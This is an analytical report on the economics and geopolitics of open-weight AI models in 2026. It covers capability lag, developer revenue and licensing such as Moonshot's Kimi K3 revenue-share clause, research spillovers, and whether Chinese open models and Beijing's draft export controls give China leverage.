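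On hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different index, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened again. Barry's estimate raises a doubt about Lambert's comparison, since GLM-5.3 may have matched the closed models available shortly before Mythos and not Mythos itself.

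A lag in months is easier to interpret as a difference in what the models can do. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long, where length means the time a skilled person would need. This matters for a job that would take someone twelve hours. Mozilla found that either kind of model can do a job of less than eight hours, so many ordinary users would hardly notice the lag.

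### What would people have had anyway?

Open models trail closed ones, which limits what an open release can add. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone who could buy access to Claude Fable 5.1 had been able to use a model of that quality for two months. For those customers, the release made an existing capability cheaper or more private. It gave new capabilities only to people who couldn't use the closed model because they lacked the money, couldn't send their data to an outside provider, or would have been blocked.

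According to AISI, the lag also gives organisations with access to the best closed models time to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. An open release that cut the lag from six months to three would halve that time.

More generally, a release adds only what a person couldn't already get from another open model, a paid service or their own training. In terms of capability,

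added capability = max(0, score of the new model − score of the best alternative that person can use)

The table applies this to Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, using Raschka's scores for 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368.

| User | What Kimi K3.1 Pro (337) adds | What Ergo (323) adds |
|---|---|---|
| A company that can buy any closed model | Nothing | Nothing |
| A hospital that must run the model on its own servers | Up to 14 points | Nothing |
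| A defence contractor that must do the same and can't use Chinese models | Nothing | Its lead over the next-best American open model |

The hospital gains at most 14 points from Kimi, because without it the hospital could have used Ergo or perhaps a Chinese model better than Ergo. A criminal whom the closed companies would block is in the same position. Both want a capable model that nobody else can watch or switch off, so a developer can't easily offer one to the hospital without also offering it to the criminal.

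Releasing the most capable open model therefore has the largest effects, good and bad. Releasing a less capable one adds little dangerous capability but can still be useful in ways the index doesn't measure. For example, Ergo gives American organisations an alternative to Chinese models, and a model with a modest score might be the first to run on a phone or handle a particular language well.

Applying the test to one release at a time can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose five labs each publish an equally good model in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its own release added nothing, because people could have used the other four, but together they may have given millions of people a capability they would otherwise have lacked. A company deciding whether to publish should consider its own contribution, but a government deciding whether to allow open releases at all should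 consider their combined effect.

For the same reason, a country can contribute more than any one of its companies. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, Zhipu or DeepSeek might soon have released something similar. If no Chinese lab released weights, users would have to rely on models like Ergo, which is about three months further behind. The difference might be more than three months, because American developers have also learned from Chinese releases.

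### Is a gift also influence?

An open release changes what people can do, but the developer gains influence only if the release also changes what they choose to do. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that spreading models does both, and that the country whose models become the world's building blocks will have lasting influence over security, standards and trust. The article doesn't explain much about how this would happen, but there are two plausible ways it could.

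An open release can give its developer influence through a shared technical approach. If other labs copy DeepSeek's design, chipmakers and programmers have a reason to make that design run faster, and DeepSeek's next model benefits from their work. Researchers who study Qwen because it is convenient produce findings that Alibaba can use. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says that institutions abroad now use Chinese open models as research samples. This influence over how people build AI can outlast the popularity of any one model, since competitors keep using a good design in their own products.

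When competitors adopt a developer's design, the developer gains influence over methods but can't direct it. A rival can use DeepSeek's design to overtake DeepSeek, and chips that run the design well will run the rival's model just as well. DeepSeek could also have spread much of the idea by publishing a paper, though the weights let competitors check that it worked. The Open Source Initiative notes that developers' decisions become "the defaults downstream", but those defaults last only until users change their base model.

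An open release might also earn goodwill. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore called the collaboration with Alibaba an important milestone for making AI more representative of Southeast Asia. Teo's colleagues presumably felt some gratitude to Alibaba, but within a year the programme had also built on Nvidia's models. Many other beneficiaries, such as a farmer who gets a diagnosis from an app, never learn whose model they are using, so they have no reason to feel grateful to the country it came from.

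Giving models away can also cause suspicion. The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid to remove it. The low price that attracts American companies to Chinese models is part of what alarms the chairmen. If attacks that use open models become more damaging, the models' developers may get some of the blame.

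Goodwill should be greatest when a release gives people something they couldn't get elsewhere, as Meta's did in 2023 and DeepSeek's did in January 2025. As more companies release comparable models, users still benefit from every release, but they have less reason to be grateful to any one developer.

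## What does the developer get back from a free release?

A developer can make money from a free model by selling something people use with it, such as computing power or access to a hosted version. A release may also bring in useful ideas from outsiders, shape how researchers work, or force competitors to cut prices. The money is easiest to trace at companies that already sell computing power or run a popular service. The other returns are harder to measure, and competitors often share them.

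### Selling computing and chips

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. A language model and the computers that run it are complements. Suppose a shop will pay at most $100 a month for a chatbot. If the model costs $60 and the computing costs $60, the shop buys neither. If the model is free, the shop buys the computing, and the computing company could raise its price to $100.

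The developer benefits only if it sells enough of the computing itself. Giving the model away pays if

s × n × k > L

Here *n* is the number of extra computing customers the free model creates, and *k* is the yearly profit on each. The developer wins a fraction *s* of those customers and gives up *L*, the profit it could have made by selling the model. Suppose a release leads 10,000 more companies to rent computing, each worth $2,000 a year in profit, and the developer could have made $5 million in profit by selling the model. A cloud company that wins 10% of the new customers gains $2 million, which is less than the $5 million it gave up. One that wins 80% gains $16 million.

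Alibaba gives Qwen away and rents out computing power, and Sharma describes Qwen as a funnel into Alibaba Cloud. The table shows Alibaba's results for July to September 2026, as 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Profit here means adjusted EBITA, which leaves out interest and tax.

| Alibaba business | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | RMB 61.0 billion (about $9.1 billion) | RMB 8.8 billion profit |
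| AI-related products (part of the cloud business) | RMB 17.9 billion | Not given separately |
| AI lab and Qwen apps | RMB 4.4 billion | RMB 10.5 billion loss |

AI-related products brought in 29% of Alibaba's cloud revenue, and their sales had at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. The company credits them with much of the 67% growth in recurring revenue from external cloud customers, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026).

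The RMB 17.9 billion is a rough upper limit on what Alibaba earns through its cloud from free Qwen models, and the true figure could be far lower. Part of the cloud's growth came from AI labs that needed computing to train and run models, and much of that work may be unrelated to Qwen's free weights. Carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies also bought more computing, and many might have bought it from Alibaba even if Qwen had been closed. The total also excludes Qwen use on other companies' clouds, such as when a developer in Seoul runs it on an American one.

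The quarter's loss at the AI lab and apps was larger than the cloud division's entire profit, so even if Qwen earned all of that profit, Alibaba's AI work as a whole still depends on money from elsewhere. Part of the loss came from running the Qwen app for consumers, so it isn't only the cost of giving models away.

Alibaba has also tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, according to Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects. If free weights reliably brought in cloud customers, Alibaba would have had less reason to withhold that model's weights.

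Nvidia is in a stronger position because its chips run most developers' models. A bank that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips is worth as much to Nvidia as one that runs Nvidia's own Nemotron. So Nemotron raises chip sales only if it attracts people who wouldn't have used another open model, or keeps customers from buying a competitor's chips.

AMD sells fewer AI chips than Nvidia, which helps explain why it mostly converts other developers' large models instead of training its own. Conversion is cheap and gives customers one less reason to choose Nvidia. Sales figures alone can't show how many chips either company sold because of its model releases, but they do show that the money can go to a different country from the one where the model was made, since an American chipmaker profits when people run Chinese models on its hardware.

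Meta earns its money from advertising and has no large cloud business for Llama to support. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 letter that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu, 2026, *Competing for the Future of AI*). Llama could help Meta by making AI features cheaper to build, but people who run Llama don't buy more advertising as a result.

### Paid access to the developer's own service

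A developer can also run its open model and charge for access. Most of the figures below come from 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a Chinese business news report from the autumn of 2026. Annualised figures project recent sales over a year.

| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | RMB 954 million (about $142 million), January–June | $1.6 billion in August |
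| MiniMax | $117 million, January–June | Over $800 million in August |
| DeepSeek | About RMB 475 million ($71 million), January–July | Not given |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over $300 million in mid-June |

Zhipu's sales in the first half of the year would come to about $285 million over a full year, and its annualised figure from August is more than five times that. Sales may have grown that fast, but 晚点LatePost notes that Zhipu and MiniMax have not clearly explained how they calculate their annualised figures. These companies also sell subscriptions and custom projects, so not all of the revenue comes from their open models.

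DeepSeek's revenue is about $10 million a month, which is small for a company whose models are so widely used. That is still about ten times what it earned in all of 2025.

Moonshot's history is the best evidence that openness can help a developer sell access. According to Interconnected, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones. American programmers, few of whom had heard of Moonshot before, then found those models cheap and useful. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, and *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put it at $300 million in June.

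Kimi K3 shows why it is hard to separate the effect of free weights from the effect of a good model. Moonshot's president announced on 18 July that revenue from business customers had multiplied since K3's launch two days earlier. Moonshot didn't release the weights until 27 July, so this early growth came while K3 was available only through Moonshot. But the promise of open weights and the reputation of earlier Kimi models probably helped.

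Investors have rewarded Moonshot even more than customers have. Its valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion around July, and by the autumn it was seeking money at $50 billion. Some of that increase reflects the fame its open releases brought, and the money investors put in can pay for the next model. But the increase is a return on open release only if investors would have paid less for a stake in Moonshot had it kept an equally good model closed.

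### Why outside hosts pay nothing

When an American hosting company runs an open model under a permissive licence, it buys the chips, sets a price and keeps the revenue. The developer has already given it permission to do so. Several hosts can offer identical weights, so customers choose the cheapest or most reliable, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech compare this to a commodity market, as Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*

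Hosting can be a large business. Fireworks AI, a California company that runs Chinese open models for big customers, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to an investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). That is more than three times Moonshot's figure for June, although Fireworks also has to pay for the computing.

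The developers couldn't have earned all of this money themselves. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, so it couldn't have served everyone who went to an outside host. Some customers would also refuse to send their data to a Chinese company at any price.

Open models account for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, according to a widely quoted Mozilla finding that probably comes from Nagle and Yue's study. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) gives the same split, based on data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace with about 1% of the world's spending on access to language models. During that period, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86.

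Mozilla's own announcement gives a different usage figure, saying that open models handle "roughly a third" of use but still earn 4% of revenue. For both numbers to describe the same market, the average price of an open token, relative to a closed one, would have to be

(4 / 33) / (96 / 67) ≈ 0.08

Open models would then cost about a twelfth as much as closed ones, instead of a sixth. More likely, Mozilla combined a newer usage figure with the 2025 revenue figure. The 20% figure is certainly out of date, since Chinese models alone had around half of OpenRouter's tokens by the autumn of 2026.

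The 4% also overstates what developers earn, because it includes all customer payments for open models, even those to outside hosts. It leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines, but those companies usually pay the developer nothing either.

### Licences that ask for a share

Some developers use licence terms to recover part of the money. The table compares the main approaches.

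| Licence | Who needs a separate agreement | Naming rule |
|---|---|---|
| Apache or MIT | Nobody | None, beyond keeping the copyright notice |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Nobody | Very large products must display "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Very large products must display "Kimi K3" |
| Llama | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Derivatives must have "Llama" in their names |

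Permissive terms are still common. Five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. Llama's user limit affects only a few technology giants, so it mainly stops Meta's largest rivals from using the model freely and does little to collect money from ordinary hosts.

Moonshot's new clause targets those hosts. Under the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, the $20 million threshold applies to all the revenue of a company and its affiliates over any 12 months, not just what they earn from K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that sells access to models exceeds it. A company that uses K3 only internally pays nothing, whatever its size.

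In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The talks were at an early stage. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements, as 腾讯科技 reported in *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Moonshot and the larger companies still had to agree on how to define the revenue and how to audit the number of tokens sold.

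A share of this size could earn the developer more than its own sales do. Suppose customers spend $100 million on a model, $30 million of it with the developer and $70 million with outside hosts. If computing costs 70% of revenue, the developer keeps $9 million from its own service. A 30% share of the hosts' revenue would bring in $21 million, and the hosts would pay for the computing.

The customers may end up paying for part of this. If a host's costs are *c* per million tokens and it gives the developer a fraction *r* of its revenue, it breaks even only at a price of

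p = c / (1 − r)

If *r* is 30%, the price has to be at least 43% above the host's costs. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that most of the seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter at its release charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. 腾讯科技 considers this surprising because the hosts have different costs, though it found no evidence that Moonshot set their prices. The hosts may have copied Moonshot's price while few companies could run such a large model.

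The clause also creates a legal risk for Moonshot because, as Interconnected argues, earning revenue makes a developer easier to regulate. An American company that downloads free weights may not be doing business with their developer. The export-control expert Peter Harrell argues that courts might treat the download as an exchange of information, which the government has less power to block. But a revenue-sharing contract is plainly a transaction, so the government could use sanctions or trade rules to stop it.

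### Free research and development

Supporters of open releases also argue that outsiders' work improves the developer's later models. The largest comparison of original models with their derivatives is in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses Hugging Face leaderboard results from April 2023 to March 2025 for 189 official American and Chinese releases and 1,792 models that other people made from them. The results cover six tests, including mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions.

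Jin and colleagues sorted the models into three size groups. For each group, country and test, they tracked the best score so far, month by month, among official models and among derivatives. The best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the best official models in every size group. Their advantage was largest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and shrank as models got bigger.

The typical derivative may still not have been better than its original. The comparison uses the best score on each test separately, so one derivative could lead in mathematics while doing worse at everything else. There were also more than nine derivatives for every official model, so the best derivative scores will be high partly by luck.

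The number of attempts could affect the best score. One of the paper's smaller comparisons includes 287 derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 33 of a similar Qwen model. If fine-tuning achieved nothing and scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the 33 would be expected to score about four points above average and the best of the 287 nearly six. Some fine-tuners may also have trained on material close to the test questions. Still, the pattern across model sizes suggests some real improvement, because small models have more room to improve.

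The study didn't test whether Meta or Alibaba could use these gains. In an open-source software project such as Linux, a volunteer's correction can become part of the next version, but a model developer can't add a volunteer's altered weights to a new model it has trained separately. The developer can still study the altered model, reuse any published training data and try the same method. Meta can do the same with derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, although a method that works on Qwen is more likely to work on the next Qwen than on a Meta model. Improvements that companies keep private help neither developer.

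Jamison and Yu tried to measure the benefit to the developer directly. They used 62 pairs of successive models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, and estimated

quality of next model = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × developers + 0.03 × ln(size)

Quality is a benchmark score from 0 to 1, and "developers" means people who had built on the current model. The equation leaves out a constant for each company. By this estimate, having 100 more outside developers is associated with a score 0.05 higher for the next model. The average model in the data had about 24 outside developers, which would add 0.012 to an average score of about 0.25.

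That is a modest gain, and the evidence for it is weak. The result barely passes a loose test of statistical significance, and the data cover only five companies. Popularity and later improvement could also share a cause. A team that is improving quickly will attract more developers now and release a stronger model next time, even if it learns nothing from them.

Jamison and Yu mainly conclude that immediate benefits cover less than half the cost of openness, so companies must expect larger benefits later. But they couldn't observe that cost, so they inferred it by assuming that companies had chosen the most profitable degree of openness. They then attributed whatever current benefits couldn't justify to expected future benefits. If Meta misjudged the value of openness, or a Chinese company released weights to please its government, their method could count the unexplained cost as expected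 future profit.

In one estimate, Alibaba was the only one of four companies with a clear short-term return; the results for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were too uncertain to tell. This fits the theory of complements, since Alibaba has a large cloud business. But the estimate isn't based on Alibaba's accounts, so it doesn't show that the cloud business caused the difference.

### Research topics and technical conventions

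A popular open model can affect what scientists study and what they find. One example is the research on training by reward that Lambert described, most of which was done on Qwen. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo, an American open model.

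The difference seems to come from Alibaba's earlier training. The Qwen model often wrote code while solving problems, which helped it get the right answer. Almost any reward training made it do this more often. A researcher who tested a new method only on Qwen could therefore credit the method with an improvement that came from Qwen's existing tendency to write code.

Alibaba's decisions thus affected what other scientists believed about AI training, probably unintentionally. But this influence shrinks once people notice it, because reviewers can ask researchers to repeat their experiments on other model families.

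Jin and colleagues searched more broadly, looking for mentions of five model families in the titles and abstracts of papers. Researchers in China and the United States mentioned Chinese open models at roughly similar rates. That seems to conflict with Dunivin's finding that researchers at Chinese institutions were far more likely to rely on them. But an abstract may mention Qwen only as one of several models being compared, so Dunivin's data are better evidence of preference.

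American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers avoid naming Chinese models, so the patents understate how much these models are used commercially. Patent applications also usually stay secret for 18 months, which may explain part of the gap. A company that hides its use of Qwen does little for Alibaba's reputation.

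DeepSeek has tried to influence hardware as well. In August 2025 it released a model that used an unfamiliar number format, which it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Sharma reports that when DeepSeek released a new model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. If chipmakers design for DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek could get cheaper computing and depend less on Nvidia. The chipmakers and the Chinese government might gain more than DeepSeek, because other companies' models can run on the same chips.

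A company doesn't need to release weights to set a convention. Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 shows users how to send the model requests in OpenAI's API format, which became common while OpenAI's leading models were closed. OpenAI earns nothing when someone uses that format with Kimi. The convention also makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI, since their software already works with competitors' models.

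### Lower prices for competitors

An open release can hurt a competitor even if it wins no loyal users. Suppose a closed model gives better answers than an open one, and a customer values the difference at *v* per million tokens. The most that the closed model's owner can charge that customer is

p_closed = p_open + v

If the open model costs $0.23 and a customer would pay $1 more for the closed model's better answers, the closed company can charge that customer at most $1.23. A new open model can lower that limit by costing less or by narrowing the difference in quality. The closed company then earns less, even if the customer never tries the open model.

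Prices have fallen by up to 50-fold in three years, according to Mozilla. Competition from open models may explain part of this, but chips and software also became more efficient, and closed companies undercut one another. A venture capitalist quoted by Yicai Global says a leading American model is highly profitable for only about six months before its price starts to fall. The drop could come because an open model has caught up or because another closed company has released something better.

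Nagle and Yue's data suggest that the pressure was limited in 2025, since closed models kept nearly all of OpenRouter's revenue despite their higher prices. Some customers chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle attributes this to switching costs, trust in familiar brands, legal assurances and some customers' lack of awareness of the alternatives.

Nagle and Yue also estimate that customers would have to spend $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if open models disappeared, which is at most about 3.5% of the $35 billion market they assume. If the calculation keeps closed models' prices constant, it misses the discounts closed companies gave because open models existed. By contrast, customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model is the better deal. This estimate leaves out the cost of switching, but it shows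 how much closed companies could lose if customers became less attached to them.

A company might release a model to weaken competitors, but a low price doesn't prove that motive. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so giving away weights is different from selling steel below cost. Turtel worries that free Chinese models undercut American labs, but accepts that China may support open models mainly to spread AI at home or to cope with American limits on chip exports.

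Better evidence of intent would be internal documents that count a rival's lost revenue as a benefit, or subsidies that a company receives only if it publishes its weights. Repeatedly turning down profitable licensing deals, or opening models only in markets where a particular rival made its money, would also suggest intent. Moonshot added a clause to collect money from hosts, which is evidence against such intent. Meta said it released its models partly to avoid depending on another company's AI, and cheaper models for everyone would serve that purpose.

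A government could value the damage to foreign labs even if its own companies gained nothing. But free Chinese models also limit what other Chinese developers can charge, and they lower costs for American companies that use them. To show that Beijing benefits overall, one would need evidence that American labs cut their research because of Chinese releases, and that this loss outweighed the help those releases gave the rest of the American economy.

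## Can a government use reliance on its open models as leverage?

A government can't withhold weights that foreign users have already downloaded. To have leverage, it must be able to withhold something else they need, such as chips, cloud services or the model's next version. China proposed export controls on its most advanced models in October 2026, but its companies have kept releasing them. The warnings about dependence on Chinese open models include no example of Beijing using the models to win a concession.

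### How free weights could lead to dependence

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in detail that free models could give China leverage. Sharma says developing countries choose Chinese models because they are cheap and, in the words of countries such as Malaysia, "something you can control". Sharma thinks this control is real for the weights, because a government can copy them, run them on its own machines and keep them forever.

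But weights are useless without chips, data centres, applications and trained staff, which are expensive even when the weights are free. Chinese companies supply many of these. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment and chips, launched a group of data centres in Egypt together with an Arabic language model. It has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Zhipu markets "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

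Users will also want better models as AI improves. Sharma argues that a country that can't keep up will depend on the next release, which gives power to the supplier "everyone must return to". Each purchase of Chinese chips or training also makes leaving more expensive, so a country that chose a Chinese model to stay independent could become unable to afford to switch.

This argument groups the model with products that would give a supplier leverage without it. Huawei could cut off a cloud customer in Egypt whether that customer ran Qwen or Llama. The free model adds to China's leverage only if the customer chose Huawei's cloud because of it, or if using it makes that cloud harder to leave. Neither is guaranteed, since American clouds run Qwen too.

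Leverage also depends on the size of the model. Many organisations can run an eight-billion-parameter model on their own hardware, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs far more computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a senior engineer at Zhipu as saying that most people lack the computing power to run China's most advanced models at a large scale. To use these models, they have to rent computing power from a data centre, whose owner can cut them off. Most downloads are of small models, whose users are much harder to threaten.

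Chinese legal scholars recommend open weights to their own government for much the same reason that Malaysia likes them. According to Cheung and Wang, these scholars say that a ministry using a closed Chinese model keeps its data in the country, but the provider could still stop the service. If the ministry has the weights, it can run the model offline. A foreign ministry that has the weights of a Chinese model has the same protection.

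### The Huawei comparison

Sharma compares open models to the telecom networks that Huawei built around the world. Chinese state lenders financed Huawei's customers, and a Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the resulting prices. By the time the United States seriously opposed Huawei, much of the world had already bought its equipment.

Rural networks in the United States also contained Chinese equipment, and Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove it. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and Congress had to find another $3 billion. The work was still unfinished six years after the programme began.

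These figures show how expensive it can be to leave a supplier, but they don't show that China won any concessions. The United States decided to remove the equipment because it feared spying and a wartime shutdown. Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that any state has used a Huawei backdoor for espionage.

Ethiopia's experience is closer to leverage. In 2006 ZTE, another Chinese telecom company, offered it $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition, and its repayments stretched over more than a decade. It lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. It could then play the two companies against each other, but it still depended on China.

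A country that uses several Chinese models could be in a similar position. If Alibaba raised its prices or stopped releasing Qwen, the country could move to DeepSeek, so Alibaba would have little leverage. But an order from Beijing could affect both companies at once. To protect itself from the Chinese government, the country would need an alternative from outside China, as AI Singapore has with its American base models.

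The comparison with Huawei is weaker for the models themselves. Workers have to visit each radio mast to replace its equipment, and a network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier. A model's user can install a replacement from a desk, run both models side by side and keep the old one as a backup. Sharma acknowledges that nobody can embargo weights the way they can embargo equipment, and calls today's dependence "shallow".

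Loans might give a government more leverage than models do. A country that borrowed from China to build a data centre would still owe the money after deleting Qwen. But Sharma doesn't name an AI project with a loan like Ethiopia's, so this part of the comparison is a warning about what could happen.

### Malaysia's one-day announcement

Malaysia provides the clearest test of a bundle of Chinese models and chips. In 2025 its government launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. The United States pressured Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement within a day.

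Sharma includes this case as an example of Chinese bundling, but acknowledges that it also showed Washington's leverage over Malaysia. China showed no such leverage, since Malaysia dropped a public commitment to Chinese technology almost immediately and DeepSeek's free weights gave Beijing no way to stop it.

The chips were probably a bigger problem for Washington than the model. The United States has long used export controls to limit China's progress in chips, while any Malaysian company could still download DeepSeek's weights without asking either government. Retracting an announcement also doesn't prove that Malaysia abandoned the project or stopped using the model.

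Malaysia could back down more easily because it had only just launched the project. If dozens of ministries had been using Huawei chips for five years, it would have had much more to replace. Sharma's argument is mainly about that later stage, which no country has clearly reached with AI.

### How closely are Chinese models tied to Chinese chips?

China would gain more leverage from its models if they worked well only on Chinese chips. Nvidia has this kind of advantage because many AI programs rely on CUDA, its software for programming graphics chips. DeepSeek's work with Chinese chipmakers could eventually create a similar reliance on Chinese hardware. But Sharma says moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, and American hosting companies already sell access to many of these models.

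For now, Chinese developers seem to have more trouble with Chinese chips than foreigners have with Chinese models. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs lose engineering time adapting their models to domestic hardware because advanced chips are scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that China can't yet make enough of them. A foreign government running DeepSeek on Huawei chips would need more chips than if it used Nvidia's, and would compete with Chinese companies for the limited supply.

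Some leading Chinese models may depend on American chips. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official said Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, American chip policy could affect the next Chinese release that foreign users are waiting for. Liang estimates that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States.

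The same reasoning applies to American open models. Sharma describes Nvidia as the American company most willing to help other governments build their own AI, because it wants to sell them chips. AI Singapore can keep Nvidia's Nemotron weights whatever the American government decides, but it would need that government's permission to buy more chips if their sale were restricted. American leverage over Singapore would come from the chips, and it would be just as strong if AI Singapore used only Qwen.

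### Beijing's draft export controls

China began discussing limits on its best models well before it published any rules. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June 2026, and the options ranged from simple registration to keeping future models inside China. At an earlier meeting organised by a court, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed security reviews for advanced open models and a near-ban on releasing those that affect national security.

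Chinese leaders also gave mixed signals in public. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned against treating Xi's call for openness as a final decision.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the proposed thresholds. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

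- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it had at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranked among the world's top ten on major public tests at the time of export.

The size threshold covers Kimi K3. Some recent models fall far below the computing threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about a seventeenth of it, so the top-ten ranking may cover more models than the computing threshold does. The ranking also covers the models that foreign users would miss most, because models outside the top ten have more substitutes.

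The proposed treatment of open releases is less strict than the word "restricted" suggests. The table combines Token Runner's account with the ministry's explanation to Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence, usually as soon as the company applies |
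| Sells foreigners access through an API, app or website | No export controls |
| Installs a restricted model on machines abroad | Export controls apply |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Exports a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Shares technology that is already public | No export controls |

The draft is therefore much milder than Chen's proposal. It wouldn't affect copies that are already public, and a company could usually publish a new model after some paperwork. But once companies have to apply for a licence, the government can refuse them one if it changes its mind. As Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing isn't stopping the supply but "is making clear that it can".

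The registration requirement took effect immediately. Under the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list. They must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. This gives the ministry a record of who receives each technology, although an open release has no particular recipient.

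*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV as saying that the two companies completed registration within a week. MiniMax also told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered for the open release of some models. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If People's Daily is right that it was the largest open model yet, it was well above the size threshold, so the new rules did not stop even a very large release.

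Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December. The Chinese government now has a procedure for limiting future releases, but so far it has used the procedure to register them.

If China stopped open releases but kept API access, it could gain more leverage than it has today. Foreign users who wanted the newest Chinese model would have to send their prompts to a Chinese company, which could close their accounts. Some would probably switch to American or European open models, so China would gain this power only over the users who stayed.

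### The threat to withhold the next release

Open releases are hard to use against a particular country. If Alibaba publishes new Qwen weights for everyone except Malaysia, a Malaysian company can get a copy from someone in Thailand. A licence could forbid this, as some Chinese licences already forbid use in South Korea, but to enforce it Alibaba would have to find the company and take it to court. China would have to withhold the weights from everyone to keep them out of Malaysia reliably.

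A threat to impose a general halt is less believable because it would also hurt China's own developers, who would lose much of the attention, research and outside use that their open releases bring. Thorbecke says the stakes could be enormous for the Chinese AI industry and even higher for the foreign start-ups and research institutions that depend on its models.

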